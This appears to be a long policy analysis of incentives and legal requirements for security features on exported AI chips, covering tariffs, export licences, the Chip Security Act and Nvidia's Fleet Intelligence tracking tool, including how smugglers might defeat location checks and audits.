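In January 2026, President Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* exempts chips for US data centres, research, startups and several other uses. The Commerce Secretary can exempt further uses that strengthen the American supply chain. A president could add a security condition with a new proclamation, because the underlying law allows presidents to adjust imports that threaten national security. Importers might sue if the condition seemed to have little to do with that threat.

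A promise of tariff relief is a weak incentive while AI chips are already exempt. According to Hsiao's *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (2026), $143.2 billion worth of processing units entered the United States largely untaxed in the first half of 2026 because of the data-centre exemption. The exemption may not last. The Commerce Department had until 1 July to report on the data-centre market, but no report had appeared by late August, according to Stan's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026). In September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted a broad chip tariff that would spare companies committed to US manufacturing, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

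If the exemption ended, the tariff on a $30,000 accelerator would be $7,500. Relief on 42,000 chips would then be worth more than the $310 million shortfall. But an industry group whose members include Amazon and Google estimates that ending the exemption would cost the economy $90 billion a year, so a threat to end it over one security feature would be hard to believe.

A smaller tariff would be more credible. If half of the reference firm's chips went to the United States, a 2.5 per cent tariff on chips without the feature would come to $750 per chip, or $375 million in total. The firm would have good reason to add the feature if it had to absorb the tariff itself, but during a shortage its customers might pay the extra $750.

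Chips bound for smugglers can also go from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States, so US tariffs would not apply to them. The government could therefore grant tariff relief for a chip model only if every chip of that model had the security feature, wherever the firm sold it.

### Two attempts at secure production

The Trusted Foundry programme began in 2004 by giving the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies access to IBM's American fabs, under a ten-year contract reportedly worth about $600 million. The programme supplied them with chips from vetted plants, but it didn't keep IBM in chipmaking. IBM was losing money on the business, and in 2015 it paid GlobalFoundries, which belonged to an Abu Dhabi state fund, $1.5 billion to take over the plants. Three years later, GlobalFoundries stopped developing 7-nanometre chips.

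The programme also held back the Pentagon's work on AI. The National Academies estimate that the department would have had to start around 2018 to build an AI supercomputer like the one Microsoft announced in 2020. The Pentagon's security rules at the time would have limited it to the programme's outdated 90-nanometre process.

Secure factories tend to fall behind because military orders are small. The National Academies put the cost of developing a modern chip at up to $1 billion, which is up to $100,000 per chip for an order of 10,000 but only $1,000 per chip for an order of one million. A factory's owner also has to recover the cost of very expensive machines before they become outdated, which is harder with few orders. Engineers learn to reduce defects by studying large numbers of wafers, so a factory with few orders also improves slowly. Security rules add further steps. The National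 Academies think that the Defense Department would struggle to produce competitive designs even if it could use a modern factory for free.

Secure Enclave is meant to avoid these problems by using a commercial fab. In September 2024, Intel (2024) announced an award of up to $3 billion to expand trusted production of leading-edge chips for the government. The chips are to use 18A, an advanced process Intel also offers commercial customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel confirms $3 billion award for Secure Enclave*, a separate cleanroom would be too expensive because military chips bring in only 1 to 2 per cent of revenue at foundries like Intel. Intel therefore appears to have found another way to meet the Pentagon's security standards.

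Agencies argued over who should be responsible for the programme, and Commerce eventually funded it outside the usual CHIPS Act process, according to Fortune (2024). Intel said it would still meet its Secure Enclave obligations after the government converted the award into shares. Public accounts don't include the number of chips the programme has delivered, so it is too early to call it a success, though its technology is far closer to the leading edge than Trusted Foundry's was.

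Even a successful Secure Enclave would do little for most AI accelerators, because TSMC makes the leading ones for Nvidia and AMD. To use Intel's secure production, the two companies would have to redo their chips' layout for Intel's process. That could cost a large part of the $500 million or more needed to design a leading GPU, and it might delay the chip.

### Factories outside American control

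The United States fully manufactures only about 10 per cent of the chips it needs, according to the White House. TSMC is expanding its production in Arizona and announced another $100 billion of investment there on 4 December 2026, according to *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026). After attending the groundbreaking, President Trump warned that companies without US plants could face tariffs of up to 300 per cent, depending on the industry.

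So far, the US government has mainly asked Taiwan for factories. A trade agreement includes $250 billion of new Taiwanese investment and offers lower tariffs in return for verified growth in US capacity, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Adopts a Dual-Track Approach*. The two governments could also verify secure key handling, but American negotiators might have to accept less new capacity to get it.

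Security terms in a US grant for TSMC's Arizona fabs wouldn't automatically cover its plants in Taiwan. If the terms applied only in Arizona, the best-protected chips might stay in American data centres while chips from Taiwan went to resellers in Southeast Asia. American inspectors would also need permission to enter a Taiwanese plant. An accelerator made in Arizona still needs high-bandwidth memory, much of it from South Korea. SK hynix is building a $4 billion plant in Indiana to package this memory, but doesn't expect mass production there until the second half of 2029.

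The government can influence TSMC's Taiwanese plants more easily through TSMC's American customers. Nvidia and AMD could add requirements for key handling, sample inspections and record keeping to their manufacturing contracts, which would cover their chips made in both Taiwan and Arizona. TSMC would have a strong reason to agree, because it earns far more from these customers than from CHIPS Act grants.

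## Easier export licences for chips with the features

An easier export licence would reward the design firm directly, without public spending. The government would lift a restriction on chips that have a security feature, and the firm would profit from the extra sales. But the chips could then go to places where the government had considered the risk of diversion too high, so it should agree only if the feature removes enough of that risk.

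### Who can buy accelerators now

An export licence is permission from BIS to send a controlled product to a particular buyer. BIS states in advance whether it will presume approval of applications, presume denial or decide case by case. A licence exception lets exporters who meet set conditions ship without applying. A validated end user is a buyer that BIS has vetted, so exporters can send it certain products without a separate licence each time. BIS can withdraw that status. *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024) reports that BIS did so for three entities in December 2024.

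The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) last changed the rules for accelerators on 19 November 2026, when it added licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion. The table combines that change, from its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), with earlier rules.

| Destination | Main rule for advanced accelerators |
|---|---|
| China and Macau | Licence needed. BIS decides case by case on US exports of Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and less powerful chips, and presumes denial for better ones |
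| Other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia | Licence needed, and BIS presumes denial |
| Countries on BIS's national security and missile technology lists, with some exceptions for allies | Licence needed |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Licence needed, except for US-based companies if the exporter reports the sales |
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Licence needed, except for the government, two local AI companies and eight American companies |
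| Most other countries, including Britain and Japan | No licence needed for most buyers |

Some rules depend on the customer rather than the destination country. Suppliers need a licence to sell chips to any company that is based in China or has a parent company there, wherever it operates. Since November, exporters have also needed a licence if they know that a data centre will provide a lot of computing power to such companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, in one data centre or several linked ones. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

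### Exempting the chip instead of the buyer

Most of these exemptions depend on who buys the chip. In December 2024, CNAS returned to its idea of rewarding firms with market access and proposed that new export restrictions exempt any chip with the features on a Commerce Department list. BIS had raised a similar possibility in October 2023, when it asked for ideas for hardware that could limit the training of large AI models with dangerous capabilities. It said it could exempt chips with such hardware from its controls.

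CNAS's main example was location verification. At the time, BIS presumed approval for exports to countries such as the UAE and Vietnam. Under the proposal, BIS would keep presuming approval for chips with secure location verification but presume denial for chips without it. A firm that added the feature would keep existing customers rather than gain new ones, but the decision rule counts an avoided loss the same as a gain. Officials could also use the location reports to see which countries and companies were passing chips to China, and target later restrictions at them.

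CNAS suggested adding stronger features later. With remote licensing, smuggled chips would stop working once their licences ran out. Another feature would let a chip exchange data at high speed with only a limited number of other chips. A hospital could still run AI models on a small group of these chips, but a buyer couldn't combine thousands to train a leading model. The exporter could change the limit as training methods changed.

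The UAE is no longer a good place to try this, because the most important buyers there can now get chips without a licence. The five countries added in November are more promising. Chip firms have just lost easy access to many customers there, and BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so there is still time to propose terms for chips with a particular feature.

### What the extra sales are worth

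The large firm in the reference case makes $18,000 in gross profit on each chip, so about 17,200 extra sales, or 1.7 per cent of its planned volume, would cover its $310 million shortfall. If the feature deterred 3 per cent of customers instead of 1 per cent, the firm would need about 37,200 extra sales. With a month's delay, it could need as many as 58,900.

Actual licences have been larger than the basic amount. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to two AI companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). About half the chips allowed under one of these licences would close the shortfall.

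Market access can therefore influence a firm too rich to be swayed by a grant. At Nvidia's latest sales and margin, 1 per cent more revenue would add about $870 million to gross profit every quarter, far more than a one-time grant of $100 million. A smaller firm gets less from the same offer. The rival that sells 100,000 chips would have to sell about 11,700 more, almost 12 per cent of its volume, to cover its $211 million shortfall, and it might not find that many buyers in the newly opened markets.

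These figures assume that the firm has chips to spare. During a shortage, a chip sold to Malaysia is one that a buyer in Japan or America doesn't get, and the firm gains only if the Malaysian buyer pays more. At $2,000 more per chip, it would have to sell 155,000 chips there to cover the shortfall. A firm might still want the licence in case the shortage ends, but it would probably do less to get it.

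One possible reward is faster review, which is easy to offer but worth little. If BIS answered in 30 days instead of 90, the firm would receive its profit on 17,200 chips two months sooner, which is worth about $5 million at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year. Faster review would be worth more if buyers would otherwise have gone to a rival. Saving paperwork is worth even less. BIS expected its July 2026 rule for the UAE to spare exporters about 50 applications a year, with a total saving of $950, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

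A larger quota would be a much better reward. If a country had a limit of 50,000 chips and BIS raised it to 70,000 for chips with the feature, the firm could earn another $360 million. BIS could also open a whole market by waiving the licence requirement for exports of these chips to a country such as Malaysia. O'Gara and colleagues see more scope for this in countries that are neither adversaries nor close allies than in the controls' main targets.

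With a staged rollout, BIS would release the chips in batches and have specialists attack the feature before each release. If it divided 17,200 chips into four batches of 4,300, a flaw discovered after the first batch would expose $129 million worth of chips instead of $516 million. The firm would wait longer for its profit, but BIS could approve a new feature without relying entirely on the first laboratory test.

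### What the government has asked for instead

No licence or government deal made public in 2025 or 2026 appears to have included a reward for security features in chips. BIS keeps individual licences confidential, so some may include one, but the terms of the published deals mostly concern the buyer.

The UAE agreement was a large missed opportunity. In May 2025 the United States agreed to let the country buy up to 500,000 AI chips, and the first licences covered only data centres that American companies would run, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. In the reference case, selling 500,000 chips would earn $9 billion in gross profit, 29 times the shortfall. When the Commerce Department approved the sales to G42 and Humain, it required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Under the July 2026 rule, BIS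 likewise judges applicants partly on their ability to comply and their past record.

The rules that reopened the Chinese market came closer to setting conditions for the chip itself. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an exporter of H200s must show that its sales to China won't delay chips for American customers. It can't send China more than half the processing power it has sold to American customers in the same model. The buyer must screen its customers and secure its site, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment.

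The measurements that the rule lists for this testing are of speed, memory and connections. They would show whether an exporter was shipping a better chip than it had declared, but not whether a thief could copy the chip's keys. The Bureau of Industry and Security nevertheless said in a press release that the testing would verify the chips' "performance and security". The government did ask for 25 per cent of the H200 sales, a share President Trump had announced in December 2025.

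BIS could use the same arrangement to test security features. The rule already requires the laboratory to have no financial stake in the sale and lets it choose the samples. BIS would need to add a security test and find laboratories able to run it. It might also have to relax the requirement that laboratories be headquartered in the United States, because some of the most experienced are in Europe.

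Nvidia decided to require its location tool at overseas neoclouds 11 days after the November rule took effect. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the tool will verify chips' identity and location for BIS audits. Martin adds that Nvidia will apply the new rules on remote access worldwide. Nobody has reported that BIS offered easier licences in return, so the threat of losing a market may be enough to get software installed without a formal deal.

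### Why a firm might turn down the offer

An exemption's value to a firm depends on how many sales the restriction would otherwise block. Suppose the large firm could sell 60,000 chips in the five newly restricted countries, 40,000 of them to American companies that could buy them without the feature. If BIS would also have licensed half of the other 20,000 without the feature, adding it would gain the firm only 10,000 sales, worth $180 million, and leave it $130 million short. Looser controls would reduce the reward further. If Congress made location verification compulsory, BIS could offer easier licences only for stronger features.

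An export licence is also useless if the buyer's government rejects the chip. When BIS eased the rules for the H200, White House adviser David Sacks said China was "rejecting" it, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). A location feature would probably make the chip harder to sell in China, since Chinese regulators had already questioned Nvidia about back doors.

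The rules also change faster than firms can design chips. A firm that began a three-year project in January 2024 would have seen the government impose a worldwide licence requirement in January 2025, stop enforcing it that May, reopen part of the Chinese market in January 2026, ease sales to the UAE in July and restrict five more countries in November. Firms also could not always tell from the written rules what the government would enforce. The worldwide requirement stayed in the regulations until November 2026, and BIS relied on it for the UAE while ignoring it for most other countries, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026).

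BIS can make such changes with almost no warning, because export control law exempts it from the usual period of public notice. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, has said that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". That is sensible, but it makes a promise about the rules in 2030 hard to believe. BIS also may not write those rules itself. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed its release.

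A firm may also find it cheaper to lobby for the sales than to build the feature. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of getting the same market access without the feature, BIS would have to offer it about 34,400 sales instead of 17,200 to make the feature worth building. A firm could reasonably hope for such access after the H200 decision, because Nvidia regained the right to apply for those sales without adding a new security feature.

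The government also has reason to be cautious, because attackers may find a way to copy the chips' keys after export. BIS could then refuse new licences, but it couldn't bring back the chips already exported. With a cash incentive, the government could at least withhold the final payment.

### Making the promise last

A contract would give the firm some protection against a change of policy. In the 1980s, American regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising favourable accounting rules. Congress ended that treatment in 1989, and in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its contracts. A contract with a chip firm could let BIS close a market but require the government to pay for the lost sales. If BIS closed the market after the firm had sold 10,000 of a promised 17,200 chips, the firm would get $18,000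 for each of the remaining 7,200, or about $130 million.

Congress would have to authorise the compensation and set aside the money, as it would for an advance purchase commitment. Some members would object to compensating a rich company for a national security decision. But without compensation, the firm bears the whole risk of a change in policy and will want a larger market in return.

Starting with firmware would shorten the promise from years to months. The American Bazaar, citing Reuters, describes Nvidia's location technology as an optional software update. BIS could require buyers to install such an update as a condition of an easier licence. In the reference case, if a firmware feature cost the firm $10 million and needed no extra parts, the shortfall would drop to $90 million, which 5,000 extra sales would cover. The firm could also fix flaws after export, at least on chips whose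 owners kept them online. Firmware is easier to defeat than new hardware, so the easier licence should cover fewer chips or only safer countries.

Licences that expire would limit the government's risk. Under the UAE rule, for example, G42 and its affiliate Core42 will lose their approved status on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or BIS approves them again. BIS could similarly give chips with location verification a one-year exemption and renew it only if the chips kept reporting. The expiry would stop new shipments but wouldn't disable chips already abroad, so BIS would still need to release chips in batches.

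A short licence makes the firm's reward less certain, especially if BIS can refuse to renew it for any reason. BIS should therefore state the grounds for refusal before the firm starts work. For example, it might refuse if more than 1 per cent of the chips had stopped reporting without explanation, or if the firm had left a serious flaw unrepaired for 90 days. The firm could then plan around risks it can partly control, and BIS could stop sales if the feature failed.

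## Legal requirements and the Chip Security Act

A legal requirement stops firms from exporting chips that lack a security feature, whereas an easier export licence rewards firms for adding one. Congress is close to passing such a requirement, the Chip Security Act, as part of its annual defence bill. The Act might change the chips very little, because the Commerce Department could accept inspections instead of a new feature.

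### How a requirement changes the firm's decision

Suppose the large firm in the reference case exports half of its 1 million chips. If the law required the feature for export, leaving it out would lose the firm $9 billion in gross profit, 29 times the $310 million shortfall. The firm would therefore add the feature at its own expense, and the government would pay only for enforcement.

A requirement can also make the feature cheaper for the firm, because the firm would no longer lose customers by moving first. If every American design firm had to add the feature and customers stayed, the $180 million cost of lost sales would disappear and the shortfall would fall to $130 million. Some of the $100 million private benefit might disappear too, because a firm can't charge extra for something all its rivals offer. Even if all of it did, the shortfall would still be only $230 million.

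Smaller firms would gain less from this. The rival that sells 100,000 chips would keep the $18 million it stood to lose in sales, but its shortfall would still be $193 million. That is $1,930 per chip, compared with $130 at the large firm. A requirement for new hardware could therefore strengthen Nvidia's position unless the government also paid for an open design that smaller firms could use.

If a foreign rival not covered by the law took 5 per cent of the large firm's exports, the firm would lose $450 million in gross profit, more than the original shortfall. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for Chinese customers, so buyers elsewhere had few alternatives then. They may have more by the 2030s. American export law can apply to chips that a foreign factory makes with American technology, but it is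 hard to enforce against chips that China both designs and makes.

### Where the bill stands

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with seven cosponsors from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga submitted a revised version as an amendment to the House's defence bill.

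On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a defence bill that combines the committee's version with the one the House passed in July. The negotiated bill contains the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Congress had not passed the bill as of 9 December, but the House could vote on it that week. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades, so this one will probably become law.

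The negotiators may have changed Huizenga's June text. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, describe the result only as new requirements for businesses to track their chips. They also quote a former White House official who says the negotiators softened the Match Act. The table therefore compares the 2025 versions with the June amendment, not the final bill.

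| Clause | 2025 versions | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 180 days in May, one year in July | One year |
| What exported chips need | Location verification | A way to check whether someone has illegally diverted the chip |
| Site audits and company statements | Added as options in July | Accepted as options |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Compulsory | Commerce may require them |
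| Stronger mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Notice to Congress before a waiver | 7 days in the July draft | 30 days |

### The clauses one by one

#### Chips covered

Huizenga's June text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), covers advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them if they are designed or marketed for data centres. It excludes CPUs, network switches and gaming GPUs, although some customers buy gaming GPUs in bulk to train AI. It also exempts foundries from responsibility for chips that other firms design, so TSMC would not be responsible for the chips it makes for Nvidia.

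The requirement doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, which leaves a gap for smugglers who buy there. In the scheme that moved $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, prosecutors say workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand before the GPUs left the country. A firmware feature on every chip would cover such cases, but the Act wouldn't require Nvidia to install it on chips it sells in the United States.

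#### Deadline

If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the Commerce Department would have to report to Congress by 29 July 2027 and issue a draft rule by 27 September. The final rule would be due at the end of the year, which is too soon for new silicon because CNAS expected that to take at least 18 months. The bill also limits Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. The first rule would therefore have to rely on inspections, firmware and the keys that chips already contain.

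The June text gives Commerce another way to require less. Rehman quotes the committee's March version, which required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version requires Commerce to act only as far as is consistent with its own recommendations to Congress. If the department recommended weak measures in July 2027, it would have little obligation to require stronger ones in December.

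#### Reporting duty

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July, would have required exporters to tell BIS if they obtained credible information that a chip had moved, changed users or been tampered with. An exporter that never checked would have had nothing to report. The 2026 versions improve on this by requiring a report whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still where it should be, including when a chip stops responding, after a reasonable time for repairs. However, the March text said that the final rule "includes" this duty, while the June text says only that it "may include" it.

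Without the reporting duty, BIS would depend on companies to volunteer bad news about their own customers. The clause creating this duty is probably the most valuable one for Commerce to use in full, since it costs little and applies whichever mechanism the department chooses.

#### Study of further mechanisms

Two years after the Act becomes law, and each year for three years after that, Commerce would have to assess whether stronger mechanisms are worth adding, including their costs, their effect on a chip's performance and what it would cost a smuggler to defeat them on a large scale. Commerce could then require them within two years of completing an assessment. If it required a new hardware feature after the first assessment, the feature might not become compulsory until the end of 2030.

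The May 2025 bill called for a wider study that included ways to verify what work a chip is doing and to change how an illegally acquired chip functions. The June text mentions neither, though Commerce could still study other methods it considers appropriate.

The June text directs Commerce to develop incentives for firms to adopt the mechanisms, and to recommend looser export rules for chips that have them. The July 2025 draft had suggested faster licence processing. The Act could therefore lead to the kind of licence reward that CNAS proposed, but it doesn't guarantee one, so a design firm can't count on that reward when planning a three-year project.

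#### Kill switches and hardware changes

The June text does not direct Commerce to require location verification that needs physical changes to hardware, or any mechanism that might hinder the chip, such as a kill switch or a geofence (which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area). The July 2025 draft ruled out any requirement for a "hardware-based" method, which might have excluded a GPU that signs its own replies. The June wording seems to allow signed replies if the GPU can produce them with new firmware and the keys it already has.

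The clause gives foreign customers some protection but no guarantee against kill switches. It covers only what the Act doesn't order Commerce to do. It doesn't prohibit kill switches, and the text leaves the department's other export control powers intact.

#### Waiver for foreign competition

Commerce would have to compare American chips with foreign ones each year. It could waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security interests, and if its other export powers hadn't dealt with the foreign chips. To issue a waiver, it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. The July 2025 draft would have made Commerce first try extending American controls to competing foreign chips. That order makes sense because extending the controls would keep the security feature in use, while a waiver would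 remove it from American chips as well.

### Complying without a new feature

Site audits would satisfy the June text, which defines a "chip security mechanism" to include periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site. The definition also includes periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, made by an American company or another that Commerce considers reliable. Timed signals from a trusted server also qualify. If Commerce accepted audits and statements everywhere, every exporter could comply without adding any feature to a chip.

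The May 2025 bill would have required chips to be "outfitted with" location verification. The July draft changed this to "secured by" and added audits and company statements to the accepted methods. The Commerce Department can set different rules for different regions and companies, so it could still require timed signals where the risk of smuggling is highest.

A company statement is reasonable for some owners. Amazon, for example, would risk a great deal for little gain by smuggling chips out of its own data centre in Malaysia. According to the text, such a company should also have secure control over the operation, repair and disposal of its chips, which would make it harder to report working chips as scrap.

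Audits are much less reassuring when the buyer is suspected of smuggling. The Super Micro defendants allegedly used dummy servers to fool auditors, and those audits could have met the Act's definition. Rehman, who stresses that she isn't an expert, adds that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a smuggler might have time to prepare. Commerce could fix much of this in its rule, without new chip hardware, by requiring unannounced visits, choosing the auditor itself and having the auditor collect signed replies from a random sample of GPUs.

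The cost of audits also limits how much firms would spend to avoid them. Suppose the large firm's exported chips were in 100 data centres and the firm paid $50,000 for each audit visit. Quarterly audits would cost $40 million over two years, so the firm would choose them over a $310 million hardware feature, no matter how much better the feature was.

Commerce could also use audit costs to encourage firmware. If it required monthly audits of ordinary chips but only yearly audits of chips with secure location verification, the firm would pay $120 million over two years for auditing ordinary chips and $10 million for auditing chips with verification. The $110 million saving would cover the $90 million shortfall for the firmware feature that costs $10 million to develop. It would not cover the shortfall for new hardware, so the audit requirement would still need to come with a grant, a purchase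 or better market access.

### Is tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association's objection that tracking is "potentially infeasible" can't apply to every way to comply, because Nvidia already checks some chips at customers' sites after shipping them. The dispute is about the timed-signal option, where the industry's position has become harder to defend. Representative Foster, a former Fermilab physicist, has said that Nvidia's representatives responded to the idea in private talks with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. Nvidia's later actions fit his account.

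Companies that make tracking technology signed a letter supporting the bill. They should know what their products can do, though the law would also bring them customers. The association's members would pay for the tracking, so both groups have a financial reason for their view.

National security campaigners support the bill because they want to stop smuggling. *Action Alert* (2026), from the advocacy group FDD Action, told members of Congress that the bill would make chip manufacturers use technical measures to detect and prevent smuggling. That describes what supporters hope for better than it describes the bill's text, because a site audit isn't a technical measure on a chip and finds smuggling only after it has happened.

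The association's point about testing is stronger. Software that correctly locates an honest customer's GPUs may still fail when a smuggler controls the server. Under the June text, Commerce would study how easily smugglers could defeat the stronger mechanisms it considers, and that study should also cover the first mechanisms.

### Back doors and foreign trust

The bill caused trouble for Nvidia in China long before Congress was ready to pass it. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in the H20, the GPU it had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips.

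Nvidia answered that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that the chips also had no kill switches or spyware, and shouldn't. He argued that hackers could exploit a secret control built into a chip, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He distinguished such controls from optional software that the owner manages, such as a phone's tracking feature.

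Reber's argument is strong against remote shutdown but much weaker against a location check, which gives nobody control of the GPU. China and Nvidia also had other interests. China later discouraged its companies from buying the H20, but it wanted them to use Chinese chips anyway, so the accusation may have been partly a pretext. Nvidia was trying to save sales in China and avoid a new legal requirement at home.

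Buyers in friendlier countries matter more to the Act's success, because they can legally buy the chips. CSIS warns that these buyers could shift to politically neutral suppliers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund has said that location data would normally stay with companies, but the June text doesn't guarantee this. It would let Commerce keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, and require anyone from the designer to the distributor to supply the information. Existing export law would protect much of this record from public disclosure, but wary foreign buyers are worried about the US government, which would still have it. The text does ask Commerce to explain how its rule would work in countries that restrict the export of data.

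Rehman, by contrast, would make the record compulsory because it could help verify a future treaty. The two aims only partly conflict. Commerce could limit the record to each chip's country and owner, and promise to use it only to enforce export controls. Congress could make that promise more believable by writing it into the Act.

### Nvidia under pressure

In May 2025, the month Huizenga introduced the bill, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He pointed out that one of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. Nvidia's policy on tracking changed considerably between the two statements.

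#### What Fleet Intelligence can verify

Fleet Intelligence began in December 2025 as optional software for monitoring GPUs across several data centres. It could indicate which country the chips were in, but Nvidia wouldn't tell Reuters whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The tool assesses location from data the server reports and from delays in the server's communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

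The tool can tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it is in. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal in optical fibre travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even a small delay in the server could hide a move across a city. Data centres in Singapore and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru can be less than 20 miles apart, so the tool might not always be able to tell which of the two countries a chip is in.

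The simplest way for a customer to cheat is to disconnect the GPU and blame a fault. Someone who controls the server could also try to alter the data it reports. If the server rather than the GPU answers the timed check, a smuggler could answer it from another computer at the approved site and forward the identity check to the real GPU in China. If the GPU signed each timed reply itself, this would work only if the smuggler could copy the GPU's key.

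Fleet Intelligence is therefore most useful for finding careless smugglers and deciding which sites to inspect. It also lets honest customers show a BIS auditor a record of their chips without opening every rack.

#### From an option to a requirement

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for overseas neoclouds. This was a large change from Reber's position, since the tool would no longer really be optional. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no start date. It is also unclear what the company would do if a neocloud refused, though the obvious penalty would be to stop supplying it.

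The tool then covered about 100,000 GPUs, fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported, and customers who volunteered for tracking were probably not the ones most likely to smuggle. The requirement should reach riskier buyers, but only those that Nvidia knows about and classes as neoclouds. A shell company that ordered servers from a reseller and claimed to use them for its own business might escape it.

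Nvidia also created a team for intelligence and national security and the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to Huang and the board. Its chief security officer will report directly to Huang, and the board has set up a committee on national security and export controls. These changes may help Nvidia notice suspicious orders, but they don't change the chips themselves, and a future chief executive could reverse them much more easily than a hardware feature.

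#### What moved Nvidia

The timing suggests that no single event changed Nvidia's policy. Huang resigned in November after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. He returned on 23 November, a week before the company announced its new requirement. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that House investigators questioned him for more than 11 hours the day after the announcement.

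But Nvidia had begun to tighten its rules before he resigned. By early November, it required cloud providers in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to a report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The scandal can't explain that decision, or the release of Fleet Intelligence almost a year earlier. The bill, the Super Micro indictment, the reports about Megaspeed and customers' ordinary demand for tools to manage their GPUs are more plausible explanations.

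The scandal probably helps explain why Nvidia made a broad public announcement at the end of November. BIS's new rules on remote access, which had just taken effect, were another likely cause. Nobody outside the company can say with much confidence how much each mattered.

The controversy seems to have affected the bill more than the tool. The Business Times reports that in 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, backed by the White House, that got a similar chip measure removed from the defence bill. A year later, the chip measures stayed in. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed to include them shortly before he questioned Huang, so the hearing didn't persuade him, though the revelations that led to it may have. By then, both parties were openly critical of Nvidia. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026),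 Scott, a Republican, says that "our national security was jeopardized", and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accuses Huang of putting it at risk for profit.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to act before Congress did. If its Fleet Intelligence tool became an accepted way to comply with the Act, Nvidia would face little extra cost, while AMD and smaller rivals might have to build an equivalent. Nvidia could also cite the tool to argue against stronger requirements. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told senators that Fleet Intelligence helps detect smuggling but that no company can stop it alone. That is true, but it also implies that the government is partly responsible for stopping it.

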